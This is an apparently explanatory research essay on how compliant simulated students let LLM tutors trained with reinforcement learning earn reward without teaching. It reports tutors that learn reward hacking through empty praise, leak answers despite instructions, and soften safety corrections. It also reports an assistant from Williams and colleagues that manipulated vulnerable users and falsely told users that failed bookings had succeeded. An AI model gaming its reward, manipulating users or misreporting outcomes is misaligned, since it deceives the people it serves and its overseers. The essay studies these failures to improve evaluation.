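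In a simulated lesson, the tutor wants the pupil to give the correct answer, 57, which the model can already produce. Even a weak tendency to please might then be enough to make the model drop its role. This would explain how flip rates above 90% can occur in models that aren't especially sycophantic as assistants, and why the flips look like problem-solving even if that tendency triggers them. This is a guess, because the comparison is between different models and different tasks, but it seems better than any of the four explanations alone.

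### The experiment that would separate them

The most direct check would be to run the same feedback test on one model after each stage of its training. The copies of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 that Yang, Zehr and colleagues used are public, and so are Do and colleagues' prompts. If preference training causes the compliance, flip rates should rise sharply between the instruction-tuned copy and the preference-trained copy.

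Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Do and colleagues tested only finished instruction-tuned models, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested the copies only as assistants.

Models often get better at maths as training goes on, and that alone may make them flip more often, so the researchers would have to compare the copies on problems that all of them can solve. A pretrained model also doesn't reliably follow a prompt, so the researchers would have to give it the lesson as a transcript to continue. The later copies should get the same transcript so that the comparison is fair.

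Two additions would make the test much more informative. The tutor should sometimes only repeat the question and sometimes insist on a wrong answer, which would help distinguish a student that solves the problem again from one that defers to the tutor. Running the finished model in two formats, one with the tutor's words under the user's label and one with the whole lesson as a transcript, would show whether the tutor's place in the conversation matters.

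The answer would affect which model should play the student. If flip rates jump during preference training, developers could use the checkpoint saved just before it. If the rates are already high in the pretrained model, using that earlier checkpoint won't help.

Even a clear jump in compliance wouldn't count against preference training itself, because the result depends on which responses the model is trained to prefer. Duan and colleagues used preference training to make simulated pupils fit their profiles better. They paired each message from a real pupil with one written to fit a pupil with a different level of mastery, and trained the model to prefer the real one.

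## What a tutor learns from a student who always gives in

Simulated students' compliance, whatever its cause, affects the tutor only through the score. If the score comes only from a program that checks the student's answers, good teaching barely raises it when the student always gives in. If the score also depends on what the student says, the tutor may learn to get the student to say whatever raises it.

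### What a correct diagnosis is worth

In the simplest possible lesson, the student gives a wrong answer and the tutor sends one message. The tutor earns 1 point if the student then gives the right answer, and nothing otherwise. It diagnoses the misconception correctly with probability d, in which case the student flips at F_T, the rate for targeted feedback. Otherwise it addresses the wrong misconception, and the student flips at F_M, the rate for misaligned feedback. The tutor's expected reward is

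d·F_T + (1 − d)·F_M = F_M + d·(F_T − F_M)

A tutor that goes from always misdiagnosing the student to always diagnosing it correctly therefore gains F_T − F_M.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* measured flip rates for Qwen3-4B of 0.94 with a tutor that diagnoses perfectly and 0.93 with one that doesn't, a difference of 0.01. GRPO typically compares eight dialogues at a time, and the average of eight has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 8), or about 0.09, which is about nine times that difference. Each tutor would need nearly 5,000 dialogues for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

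An invented student might flip 80% of the time after the right diagnosis and 20% of the time after a wrong one. A tutor that always diagnosed correctly would then have a flip rate 0.6 higher than one that was always wrong. The standard error of each rate over eight dialogues is 0.14, so a handful of dialogues with each tutor would reveal the difference.

Training continues well beyond eight dialogues, and a steady advantage of 0.01 could eventually show up over the 80,000 dialogues in one pass through the ETH training set. The tutor is therefore still under some pressure to diagnose well, but anything else that changes the score by more than 0.01 will influence it more.

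GRPO also discards much of what little signal there is. If each dialogue succeeds 94% of the time, all eight dialogues succeed in 61% of groups. Every dialogue's reward then equals the group average, so the tutor learns nothing from those groups. In another 31% of groups, exactly one dialogue fails. That dialogue gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the other seven get about +0.4 each, although the failure is usually bad luck.

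How far this applies to real training depends on the student. Llama-3.1-8B, the student in the ETH loop, was less compliant in the feedback test, and perfect diagnosis would be worth 0.05 to 0.07 with it. The ETH group also left out problems that Llama solves easily, which limits re-solving. Their tutor should therefore have had a stronger incentive to help than one paired with Qwen3-4B, although it could also help by giving away the answer.

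Capable simulated students may also rarely have a misconception for the tutor to diagnose. Chang and colleagues built their simulated student on Qwen3-30B-A3B and had another model label its messages in 500 dialogues. Of those messages, 65.7% were correct attempts, 4.5% were incorrect attempts, and 1.7% showed a misconception. This simulator keeps an explicit record of what the student has mastered, so it may resist bad feedback better than a model prompted only with a wrong answer, but nobody has published its flip rates.

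### When "try again" pays best

So far, a tutor has little reason to improve but no reason to get worse. This changes if long messages are penalized, as they might be by a developer who wants short lessons. Suppose the tutor loses 0.001 points per word, a diagnosis takes 60 words and a "try again" message takes 10. After generic feedback, Qwen3-4B flipped 92% of the time, while the invented student flips 20% of the time, the same rate as after a wrong diagnosis.

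| What the tutor does | Reward with Qwen3-4B | Reward with the invented student |
|---|---|---|
| Always diagnoses correctly | 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 | 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 |
| Diagnoses correctly half the time | 0.935 − 0.06 = 0.875 | 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44 |
| Says "try again" | 0.92 − 0.01 = 0.91 | 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 |

With Qwen3-4B, "try again" scores higher than even a perfect diagnosis. It loses 0.02 points in flips but avoids 0.05 points in word penalties, and it would score higher at any penalty above 0.0004 points per word. With the invented student, the penalty would have to be 0.012 points per word, thirty times as much, for "try again" to match a perfect diagnosis.

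GRPO can make even smaller length penalties decisive. Suppose four of the eight dialogues contain a correct diagnosis and four contain "try again". With Qwen3-4B's flip rates, all eight succeed in about 56% of such groups, and their rewards then differ only by the length penalty. After GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, each "try again" gets an advantage of +1 and each diagnosis gets −1, almost regardless of whether the penalty is a thousandth of a point per word or a millionth. Across all groups, the length penalty pushes the tutor towards "try again" roughly twenty times as hard as the higher flip rate pushes it towards diagnosis.

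Real systems do penalize length, though not necessarily by the word. Chang and colleagues lower a dialogue's scores for each turn beyond the shortest completed dialogue in its group. They added this penalty after reinforcement learning had lengthened the tutor's dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. The penalty on any score is capped at 0.1, and a dialogue eight turns longer than the shortest loses at most about 0.015, but this was enough to cut the average length from 15.0 rounds to 6.9.

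The shorter lessons were not clearly worse. The judge's ratings fell from 93.3 to 88.6 for Socratic guidance and from 93.9 to 90.7 for adaptation to the student, but accuracy and control of answer leakage improved, and the overall average rose slightly. The result shows that a small penalty can strongly change a tutor's behaviour, but not that the tutor drifts towards empty messages.

A length penalty can even encourage good teaching if the student is faithful. If each message has an independent chance of working, the invented student needs an average of 1.25 messages when the tutor diagnoses correctly and five when it doesn't, so the penalty should favor correct diagnosis. For Qwen3-4B the averages are 1.06 and 1.08, so correct diagnosis saves almost no time, and the easiest way to shorten a lesson is to say less in each message.

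### Getting the student to agree

A tutor that drifts towards saying "try again" gives little help, but it isn't rewarded for getting the student to agree, because only correct answers count. Agreement can raise the tutor's score when the student's words affect it, either directly or through a judge who reads them.

Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score whenever the student claims to understand, and ending the lesson with "Does that make sense now?" raises the chance of such a claim from 30% to 95%. The question is then worth 0.065 points, more than six times as much as perfect diagnosis with Qwen3-4B. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism only requires that the tutor can influence the student's agreement more easily than its understanding.

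The tutor would gain from asking the question even without an over-compliant student. If the student said yes 57% of the time, as the tutored undergraduates did, the question would still be worth 0.027. Over-compliance increases the reward and makes other ways of getting agreement more reliable. The tutor could praise every reply, divide the problem into steps so small that the student can only agree, or avoid any question that might reveal confusion. Training could reinforce all of these habits without the tutor intending to deceive.

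The reward formula in UCO can favour agreement even though nobody designed it to. Part of the tutor's score depends on the probability the student model assigns to the most likely correct reply. Wei and colleagues calculate this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of each word or word fragment. Since each logarithm is zero or negative, longer replies tend to have lower totals. A "yes" with a probability of 90% has a total of about −0.1, whereas an explanation of 20 fragments, each with a probability of 80%, has a total of about −4.5. A tutor could therefore score better by asking questions whose correct answer is "yes" than by asking for an explanation. Wei and colleagues don't report that this happened, and their reward also penalises help at the wrong level of difficulty.

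A judge scores the dialogues of PEARL, the Socratic tutor that Chang and colleagues trained. The judge also decides whether the tutoring was complete, partly by checking whether the tutor addressed the student's mistakes and helped the student reach the right answer. If the tutoring was incomplete, the dialogue scores zero on all eight dimensions. A student that readily claims to understand could lead the judge to mark incomplete tutoring as complete.

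Chang and colleagues report no such exploitation, and their other results give some reason to doubt it. PEARL scored 13.3 points higher than its starting model according to the judge that trained it, and 15.1 points higher according to Gemini-3.1-Pro. If the tutor had mainly learned the first judge's weaknesses, its advantage should have shrunk with the second. The two judges are related, however, because the first was trained on annotations by Gemini-3-Pro. Teachers who didn't know which tutor was which chose PEARL in 64% of comparisons and its starting model in 31%. But they were also reading conversations with simulated students, so they couldn't check whether a student that sounded convinced had learned anything.

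### Training on simulated approval

The closest demonstration that models learn to extract approval comes from outside tutoring. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies. After each round, the researchers updated the assistant using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad examples, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

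They tried this in four settings. In one, the user was tempted by something harmful, such as going back to heroin, and approved of replies that encouraged it. In another, the user was unsure whether to do something harmful and would be in a better mood afterwards if they went ahead. In the third, the user wanted to book something, but the booking tool failed and only the assistant could see the error. In the last, the user asked leading questions about politics.

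The assistant behaved well in almost every case at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The assistant encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with political views however extreme. It often told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

The booking result is the closest parallel to tutoring. The user can't see that the booking failed, just as a pupil may not notice a gap in their own understanding. In both cases the person can be sincerely satisfied even though the booking or the learning didn't happen. An assistant trained on that satisfaction is rewarded for producing it, whether or not the task is done.

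Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. In the setting with tempted users, they had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, and gave the assistant notes about each user's character. The assistant learned to give harmful encouragement to those vulnerable users while behaving normally with everyone else. In one comparison, two users wrote the same message about losing their temper with staff and family, and the assistant praised the one described as independent for facing the problem but told the one described as gullible that the staff and family were to blame.

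In further experiments where 50% of users were vulnerable, the assistant could also identify them from subtle differences in their first message or from their replies to it. A tutor might recognize compliant students in the same way, perhaps because they thank it for every hint. If it trained mostly with realistic students, it could then learn to teach the stubborn ones and accept mere agreement from the others. General tests might not detect this, since the harmful assistants often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, especially when only 2% of users had been vulnerable.

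The parallel has limits. The simulated users' approval was the reward itself, whereas tutors usually also earn points for correct answers or good teaching. Williams and colleagues also designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful behaviour, arguing that some real users plausibly do. Their results show that a model can learn to exploit approval once harmful behaviour earns it, but not how often a tutor's score would allow this.

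### Tutors that learned to agree

No published training run appears to show a tutor learning to extract agreement from a student. In their survey, Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor can learn shortcuts that work only on its simulator, and that a simulator and a judge can reinforce each other's biases, but they name no tutor that learned to do this. Few studies could have shown it, since only 15 of the 88 they surveyed trained a model specifically for tutoring, and 14 used simulated students. To detect it, a study would also have to compare what students claimed to understand with what they could do, because a rising score alone doesn't reveal the difference.

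Two reports describe tutors becoming too agreeable themselves. In one, Tio and colleagues, who also trained a policy on a single equation, ran a small experiment with a conversational tutor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and a larger Qwen model scored each conversation, giving a point for each of five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The tutor began almost every turn with praise and a summary of what the student had said, along the lines of "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're...". Tio and colleagues called this reward hacking and decided not to use the model.

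The judge may have taken the repeated summaries as a sign that the tutor was adapting to the learner, though the experiment doesn't establish which quality raised the score. The tutor also acted out agreement instead of asking for it. This is still the most direct evidence that a tutor scored by a judge can learn conversational habits that make a lesson look good but do little for the student.

Tio and colleagues worry that tutors trained to be encouraging will also confirm false statements, for example by praising a student for saying that ice freezes at 32°C. Their counts don't show that training made this more common. GPT-4.1 found 40 such errors in about 148,000 words from the trained tutor, or 0.27 per 1,000 words, and one error in 679 words from the untrained Qwen model. One error is too few to establish a rate, and counting errors per word makes a tutor that fills its turns with praise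 look more accurate than it is. A better measure would be how often each tutor confirms a false statement when a student makes one.

In the other report, *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to lead groups of simulated medical students through a case. In early experiments, rewards for friendliness or a pleasant tone sometimes led the tutor to soften or avoid a correction when a student proposed something dangerous. The researchers therefore gave any reply that failed on clinical safety a score of −15, however well it did otherwise.

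This penalty, which also covered badly formatted replies, applied to 8–12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. The fall suggests that the tutor learned the rules, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting students more often. He and colleagues also don't say how common the excessive agreement was at the start.

Avoiding corrections and seeking assent are different failures, but they could easily occur together. A tutor that never contradicts a student will get fewer objections, and if a judge treats a lack of objections as evidence of understanding, both habits earn reward.

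### Reasons to expect less damage

The danger depends partly on how well the tutor diagnoses misconceptions before reinforcement learning begins. If diagnosis has almost no effect on the score, training does not systematically discourage it, so a tutor that already diagnoses well may keep doing so. Developers often teach such habits beforehand. Chang and colleagues, for example, first trained their tutor on 193,000 examples built from another model's tutoring dialogues.

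This is a good reply to the claim that a compliant student must produce a bad tutor, but it doesn't help once another part of the score favours worse teaching. In the experiments on simulated approval, Llama's good behaviour before training didn't protect it, because harmful replies received higher rewards. Even without a competing reward, random updates may slowly weaken a skill that nothing reinforces, though no experiment seems to have measured this in a tutor.

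Developers can also penalise the tutor for moving away from its starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original ones. If the penalty has weight ξ, the ideal result of training follows the earlier formula for preference training with β = 1/ξ, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as optimising the reward more strongly.

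In the example that deducts reward for each word, "try again" earned 0.03 more than perfect diagnosis. Suppose the tutor originally said "try again" 5% of the time and diagnosed correctly the rest of the time. After training, it would say "try again" about 7% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 51% of the time with a weight of 0.01. A strong enough penalty therefore limits the effect of small reward advantages, but larger ones can still overcome it, and a strong penalty also prevents useful changes. In practice, the penalty is weaker than this calculation suggests because GRPO first enlarges small differences in reward.

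Wei and colleagues used such a penalty, as did He and colleagues, who gave it a weight of 0.01. Chang and colleagues trained PEARL without one, which removed one possible restraint but doesn't make the training unsafe.

Judges could also mark down empty agreement. A judge can require the student to explain an idea, and PEARL's judge already rewards tutors for asking students to explain or check their thinking. This should make "yes, I see" earn much less reward. It works less well against re-solving, which usually comes with a plausible explanation.

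Judges are also least reliable when comparing dialogues of similar quality, which is what training most needs them to do. PEARL's judge agreed with teachers on 94.3% of pairs of dialogues that differed clearly in quality, but on only 69.3% of close pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. During training, the judge grades several conversations between the same tutor and student about the same problem. Many of these are presumably close in quality, and GRPO can turn small errors in the judge's scores into large updates.

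A better judge does help. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained to imitate ordinary conversation learned to get high scores from a small Qwen judge with long replies, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on the much stronger Claude-4.5-Opus, which the researchers had not used for training because of its cost and usage limits. That comparison doesn't show what a model would learn if it were trained against the stronger judge.

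Williams and colleagues tested judges during training. They had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, so that the assistant couldn't learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by warning someone interested in a film festival that reading subtitles can be tiring. A tutor trained with a judge that penalizes empty agreement might similarly stop asking "Do you understand?" and start avoiding the questions a student would get wrong.

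## Rewarding right answers and getting answers given away

Extracting agreement is still a conjecture, but a tutor in the ETH Zurich experiments did learn to give answers away, which researchers call answer leakage. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues expected this, so they added a penalty to discourage it and trained the same model several times with penalties of different sizes. Their results therefore show quite directly how the reward changes the tutor.

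### The reward and its penalty

Each dialogue earns

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)·λ

The first term, r_sol, is the solve rate. If six of the student's eight solutions end in the right number, r_sol is 0.75.

The second, r_ped, is the judge's verdict, either 1 or 0. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, reads the transcript four times, twice to check for leaked answers and twice to check style. The style instructions tell it to reject things like very long messages or a teacher who does most of the talking. If the judge rejects the transcript in any of the four readings, r_ped is 0.

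The researchers choose the penalty, λ, before training. If the judge accepts the dialogue, the bracket is zero and the tutor keeps the whole solve rate. If the judge rejects it, the tutor loses λ.

Suppose that in one dialogue the tutor states the answer and the student copies it into all eight solutions. In another, the tutor only gives hints, and the student gets four of the eight right.

| Dialogue | r_sol | r_ped | r at λ = 0 | r at λ = 1 |
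|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor states the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 + (0 − 1)·0 = 1 | 1 + (0 − 1)·1 = 0 |
| Tutor gives hints | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + (1 − 1)·0 = 0.5 | 0.5 + (1 − 1)·1 = 0.5 |

When a group contains four dialogues that leak the answer and four that give only hints, GRPO assigns each leak an advantage of +1 and each hint dialogue −1 if λ is 0, and the reverse if λ is 1. The two kinds of dialogue earn equal reward at λ = 0.5, the amount by which leaking the answer raised the solve rate.

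The penalty applies only when the judge detects the leak. If the judge detects a leak with probability p, leaking earns an average reward of 1 − pλ. At λ = 1, leaking would still earn a higher average reward than the hints in this example unless the judge caught more than half of the leaks.

### What the tutors learned

The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted never to reveal the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested each trained version on 500 new problems and used a judge from a different model family, Gemma3-27B, to count leaked answers. The gain is the student's solve rate after the dialogue minus its solve rate before.

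| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for leaking, the tutor ended up giving away answers in nine out of ten dialogues, despite its prompt. This happened quickly, as each run used only about a fifth of the training problems, or roughly 16,000 dialogues, and cost around $400. The runs included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its weight of 0.001 was too small to protect much against this.

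The tutor trained without a penalty often solved the whole problem in its first message. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also saw subtler shortcuts, in which the tutor did all the reasoning and left the student a fragment such as "2+3=?", so that the student technically produced the answer. A judge that checks only for the final number would miss this, which is presumably why the ETH judge's instructions also forbid revealing all the key steps at once.

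The λ = 0 tutor leaked nearly every answer, but the student solved only about 60% of the problems afterwards, a gain of 36 points over the roughly 25% that Llama solves unaided. This is probably because the tutor wasn't given the solutions and had to work them out. Before training it solved 66% of the problems, so if it always announced its own answer and the student always copied it, the student would score about 66%. The λ = 0 tutor came close to that limit. Larger untrained models fit this explanation too. Qwen2.5-72B leaked in only 61% of dialogues but produced a bigger gain, 38.7 points, as would be expected if a tutor that is better at maths gives away correct answers more often.

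A modest penalty of λ = 0.5 cut leaks to slightly below the untrained model's level and reduced the gain by only about 5 points. Beyond that the pattern is uneven, with more leaks at λ = 1 than at 0.75, but the results look like one run per setting, so small differences between neighbouring rows probably mean little. At λ = 1.5 the tutor achieved almost twice the untrained model's gain with less than a fifth of the leaks, so it must have learned something besides giving away answers. In another version, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues dropped the solve rate from the reward, leaving only the judge's verdict. Leaks fell to 3.4%, but the gain fell to 7.6 points, below the untrained tutor's.

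In one sample dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as an example of good guidance, the tutor leaks a wrong answer and the student accepts it. In the problem, someone meant to press the x² key on a calculator, pressed √x by mistake, and got 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained at λ = 0.75, had the student work out that 9² is 81, then announced that the correct answer would have been 81. It added that it wasn't giving the answer away, and asked the student what the answer should have been. The student replied 81, and the tutor congratulated it on working this out alone. A program checking the student's solutions would have caught the mistake if the student had kept 81 as its answer, so the solve rate can reveal errors that a judge reading for tone can miss.

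Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with a single student model and did not test the tutors on real students. They urge caution and proper user testing before deployment. They also say that real learning would show on a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned.

### Whose fault is the leaking?

The developers set up the simulated student to cooperate. In its prompt, they told it that it would be tested and scored, and that "it is best if you collaborate with the teacher". So some of its compliance comes from their instructions and can be explained without preference training.

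The main flaw is in the test, because the student model retakes the same problem with the whole conversation in view. A more stubborn student wouldn't have stopped the tutor from giving answers away. A real twelve-year-old who took a test with the teacher's worked answer on the desk would copy it too. Even a pupil who privately thought the teacher was wrong might write down the teacher's answer to get the mark. A year later, Macina and colleagues, from the same research group, also concluded that when the student retakes the tutored problem with the tutor's words in view, telling the student the answer is the easiest way to raise the reward.

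The reward isn't the only cause of leaked answers either. The untrained tutor already leaked in 29.3% of dialogues, since chat assistants are trained to answer questions. When Macina and colleagues switched to a new problem and hid the tutor's words, a tutor trained without penalties still gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues. Doing so no longer raised the reward but didn't lower it, so training didn't discourage it.

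Over-compliance may even reduce the reward a tutor gains by leaking the answer. If a hint leads to the right answer with probability g, and telling always does, then telling earns 1 − g more reward than the hint. Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 92% of the time after a bare "try again", so telling it the answer would add only 0.08. With a student that gave the right answer 20% of the time after the same message, telling would add 0.80. A developer who replaced a compliant student with a realistic one, and kept the same test, would probably need a larger penalty for leaking to stop the tutor from telling answers instead of giving hints.

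### When a hint is enough

The student's compliance is a bigger problem when the tutor hasn't leaked anything. Llama already solves each of the ETH training problems some of the time, so the tutor may only need to get it to try again.

A tutor that can recognise the right answer can get it into the transcript just by saying whether each attempt is correct. If a student solves a problem 25% of the time and the attempts are independent, the student would find the answer within four attempts in 68% of dialogues, and within eight, the most that a 16-turn dialogue allows, in 90%. The student could then copy the answer the tutor confirmed from the transcript into the test. The judge would find no leak, because the student produced the answer.

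This works only if the student drops a rejected answer and solves the problem again from scratch. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will give 63 every time. The calculation also overestimates the success rate, since real attempts aren't independent and most of the ETH problems are harder than this one. At a 5% solve rate, at least one of eight attempts would be right in only 34% of dialogues. Nobody has measured how much of the ETH tutors' gain came from this kind of retrying.

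The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a different purpose, *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026). The researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B to act as a student who pesters the tutor for the answer on 240 school maths problems, but their simplest version kept reverting to cooperating. With three general-purpose models as tutors, the student produced the answer itself in 61% to 75% of dialogues, while the tutors leaked it in only 4% to 14%. With the ETH tutor, the figures were 66% for the student and 17% for the tutor.

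The student answered more often when the problems were easier. With Qwen2.5-7B as the tutor, the share rose from 47% on the hardest quarter of the problems to 78% on the easiest. This is what we would expect if the student were re-solving the problems, although the tutors' hints must have helped in some cases. However, the formal description of the experiment lists the correct solution among the student's inputs, so the student may sometimes have read the answer from its own prompt. That alone wouldn't explain why difficulty mattered so much.

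A high solve rate is weak evidence of teaching, even when the leak rate is low, if the tutor can get credit in most dialogues for an answer the student could have found without help. Zhao and colleagues similarly complain that a student that solves the task itself makes the tutor look more secure than it is.

### Rewarding the next reply

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by scoring each message as the tutor writes it. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, a message's score is

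s = w·y + (1 − w)·q

where y is the predicted probability that the student's next reply will be correct, q is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w sets the balance. The researchers mostly used w = 0.5. They collected candidate messages from human tutors and three language models, paired those whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the higher one.

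The predicted chance of a correct reply averaged 0.65 for the trained tutor's messages, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for the human tutors'. According to GPT-4o's ratings, the trained tutor taught about as well as GPT-4o and almost never gave away the final answer.

An example shows how it achieved this. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract what they cost her. The human tutor's reply points out that $60 isn't the profit and says to try again, and it gets a prediction of 0.33. GPT-4o's reply, which works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total, gets 0.59. The trained tutor's reply gets 0.84. It suggests first finding the cost of half a dozen and asks, "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

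GPT-4o rated both models' messages 10 out of 10, so under the training formula they would score 0.795 and 0.92. The whole difference comes from the easier question. Almost any student who can attempt this problem can halve 50, so a correct reply is very weak evidence that the student now understands profit. The question is close to the "2+3=?" shortcut, except that the tutor still has several steps left to cover.

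A fair defence of the trained tutor is that good tutors break problems into manageable steps. The researchers say it usually asks questions that take more thought than this one, such as how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute. When they gave the teaching score no weight, predicted correctness rose no further than it had at w = 0.75, so the tutor apparently didn't start asking ever simpler sums. That may be because it learned from a fixed collection of other tutors' messages and couldn't practise its own shortcuts, as a tutor trained with GRPO can.

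The next-reply reward gives a tutor no reason to ask a hard question. A question that exposes a misconception lowers the score at that turn, even if it leads to the most useful exchange in the lesson. The ETH reward lets a tutor spend several turns on a difficult question, but the tutor also gets the full reward if it gives the answer away at the end.

The predictor seems less forgiving than some simulated students, since it rates a correct reply to "try again" as unlikely. But it was developed using dialogues from MathDial, in which GPT-3.5 played the students. The trained tutor is therefore good at asking questions that GPT-3.5 is predicted to answer correctly. Two university students compared the tutors' messages and thought the trained tutor's were the most likely to get a correct reply, but their rankings of individual messages agreed little more than would be expected by chance. The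 researchers call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

### What happens to people who are given answers

Experiments with people can at least test the assumption behind these rewards, that success while help is visible indicates learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised maths. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only its textbook and notes. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

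| Group | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports the exam result for GPT Tutor. It also reports that the students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

A solve rate measured while the student can see the tutor's words is a practice score. The students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam than those with no AI, though you would think from their practice scores alone that they had learned a good deal. Even GPT Tutor, which raised practice scores enormously, didn't raise exam scores.

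Reinforcement learning can work with inaccurate scores as long as better teaching scores higher than worse teaching. Students using GPT Tutor did outscore those using GPT Base in practice, as they did on the exam, but this may have been luck. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base gave some flawed answers, which students copied onto their practice sheets. These mistakes lowered its practice score, just as the ETH tutor's own maths ability limited what it gained from leaking answers. An assistant that always gave away correct answers could have scored as well in practice as any good tutor. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, so mistakes now do little to lower the score for giving answers away.

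Giving answers away seems to do harm even when the answers are correct. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through fraction problems, and 191, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for some problems. The assistant's prompt contained each solution, so anyone who asked could get the right answer immediately. The group with the assistant later did worse without help than the control group and gave up more readily.

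Other studies find less harm, or none. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant while learning averaged 0.62 on an unaided test, and those who hadn't averaged 0.65, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Another group, who received feedback encouraging them to reflect on how they were learning, asked the assistant for whole solutions less often and did better on the test. This suggests that handing the work to an assistant does more harm than having one available, though the feedback might have helped in other ways.

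*Beyond Access* (2026) followed a small group of statistics undergraduates and found a similar split between practice and unaided work. In the last practice session, students who used a language model without restrictions averaged 66, while guided users and students without a model both averaged about 52. In the quiz without help, the guided users came first, 16 points ahead of the unrestricted users and 23 ahead of the students without a model. The unrestricted users thus did better than the students without a model, which goes against the pattern in Turkey. The researchers grouped students by how they had actually used the model, so the guided group may have contained more diligent students. The 16-point lead could also be due to chance.

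*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes could have contributed, but the results point in the same direction as those of the experiment in Turkey.

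Even so, Adak and colleagues point to several controlled studies in which people learned more with a tutor built on a language model, generally when its help was structured or adapted to their needs. They add that some results depended on when the researchers tested learning. Of the 88 studies in their survey, only one tested people for delayed retention or transfer to new material.

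## Whether a more realistic simulated student trains a better tutor

If a simulated student's unrealistic reactions spoil the reward, training with a more realistic one should produce a better tutor. Two research groups have tried something like this, one with chess tutors and the other with general-purpose assistants. In both studies, people preferred the model trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's records. It is unclear whether realism was the reason, and neither group tested whether anyone learned anything.

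### Two measures of a simulated student

StudentSim, which Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in September 2026, is a family of 60 fine-tuned simulators, each imitating one real person: 30 chess players, 15 English learners and 15 maths students. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so a small Qwen3-4B model first learns what students of the subject have in common, such as their usual mistakes, from the pooled records of 100 or 200 people. It then trains briefly on the records of the person it will imitate.

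Yang and colleagues score a simulator on two measures. One is behavioural fidelity, which is how closely the simulator's response to a new problem matches the real person's. In chess, this is the share of positions in which it picks the player's move. In maths, it is how often the simulator picks the student's own answer from four options, where the other three are common answers from other students. For English essays, it is how closely the number and types of mistakes match.

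Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator gives the right response after receiving the problem, the person's wrong response and a tutor's message about it. In chess, the right response is the move that the program Stockfish rates best.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
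| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim's lead in fidelity is less impressive than it looks. In maths, the real students answered correctly in 70.6% of the test records, so a simulator that solved every problem would score 0.71 and beat StudentSim. In chess, StudentSim's prompt included a list of likely moves from Maia2, a model that predicts human chess moves, while GPT-5.4's prompt did not. Maia2 scores 0.45 by itself, so the list could account for most of the lead over GPT-5.4.

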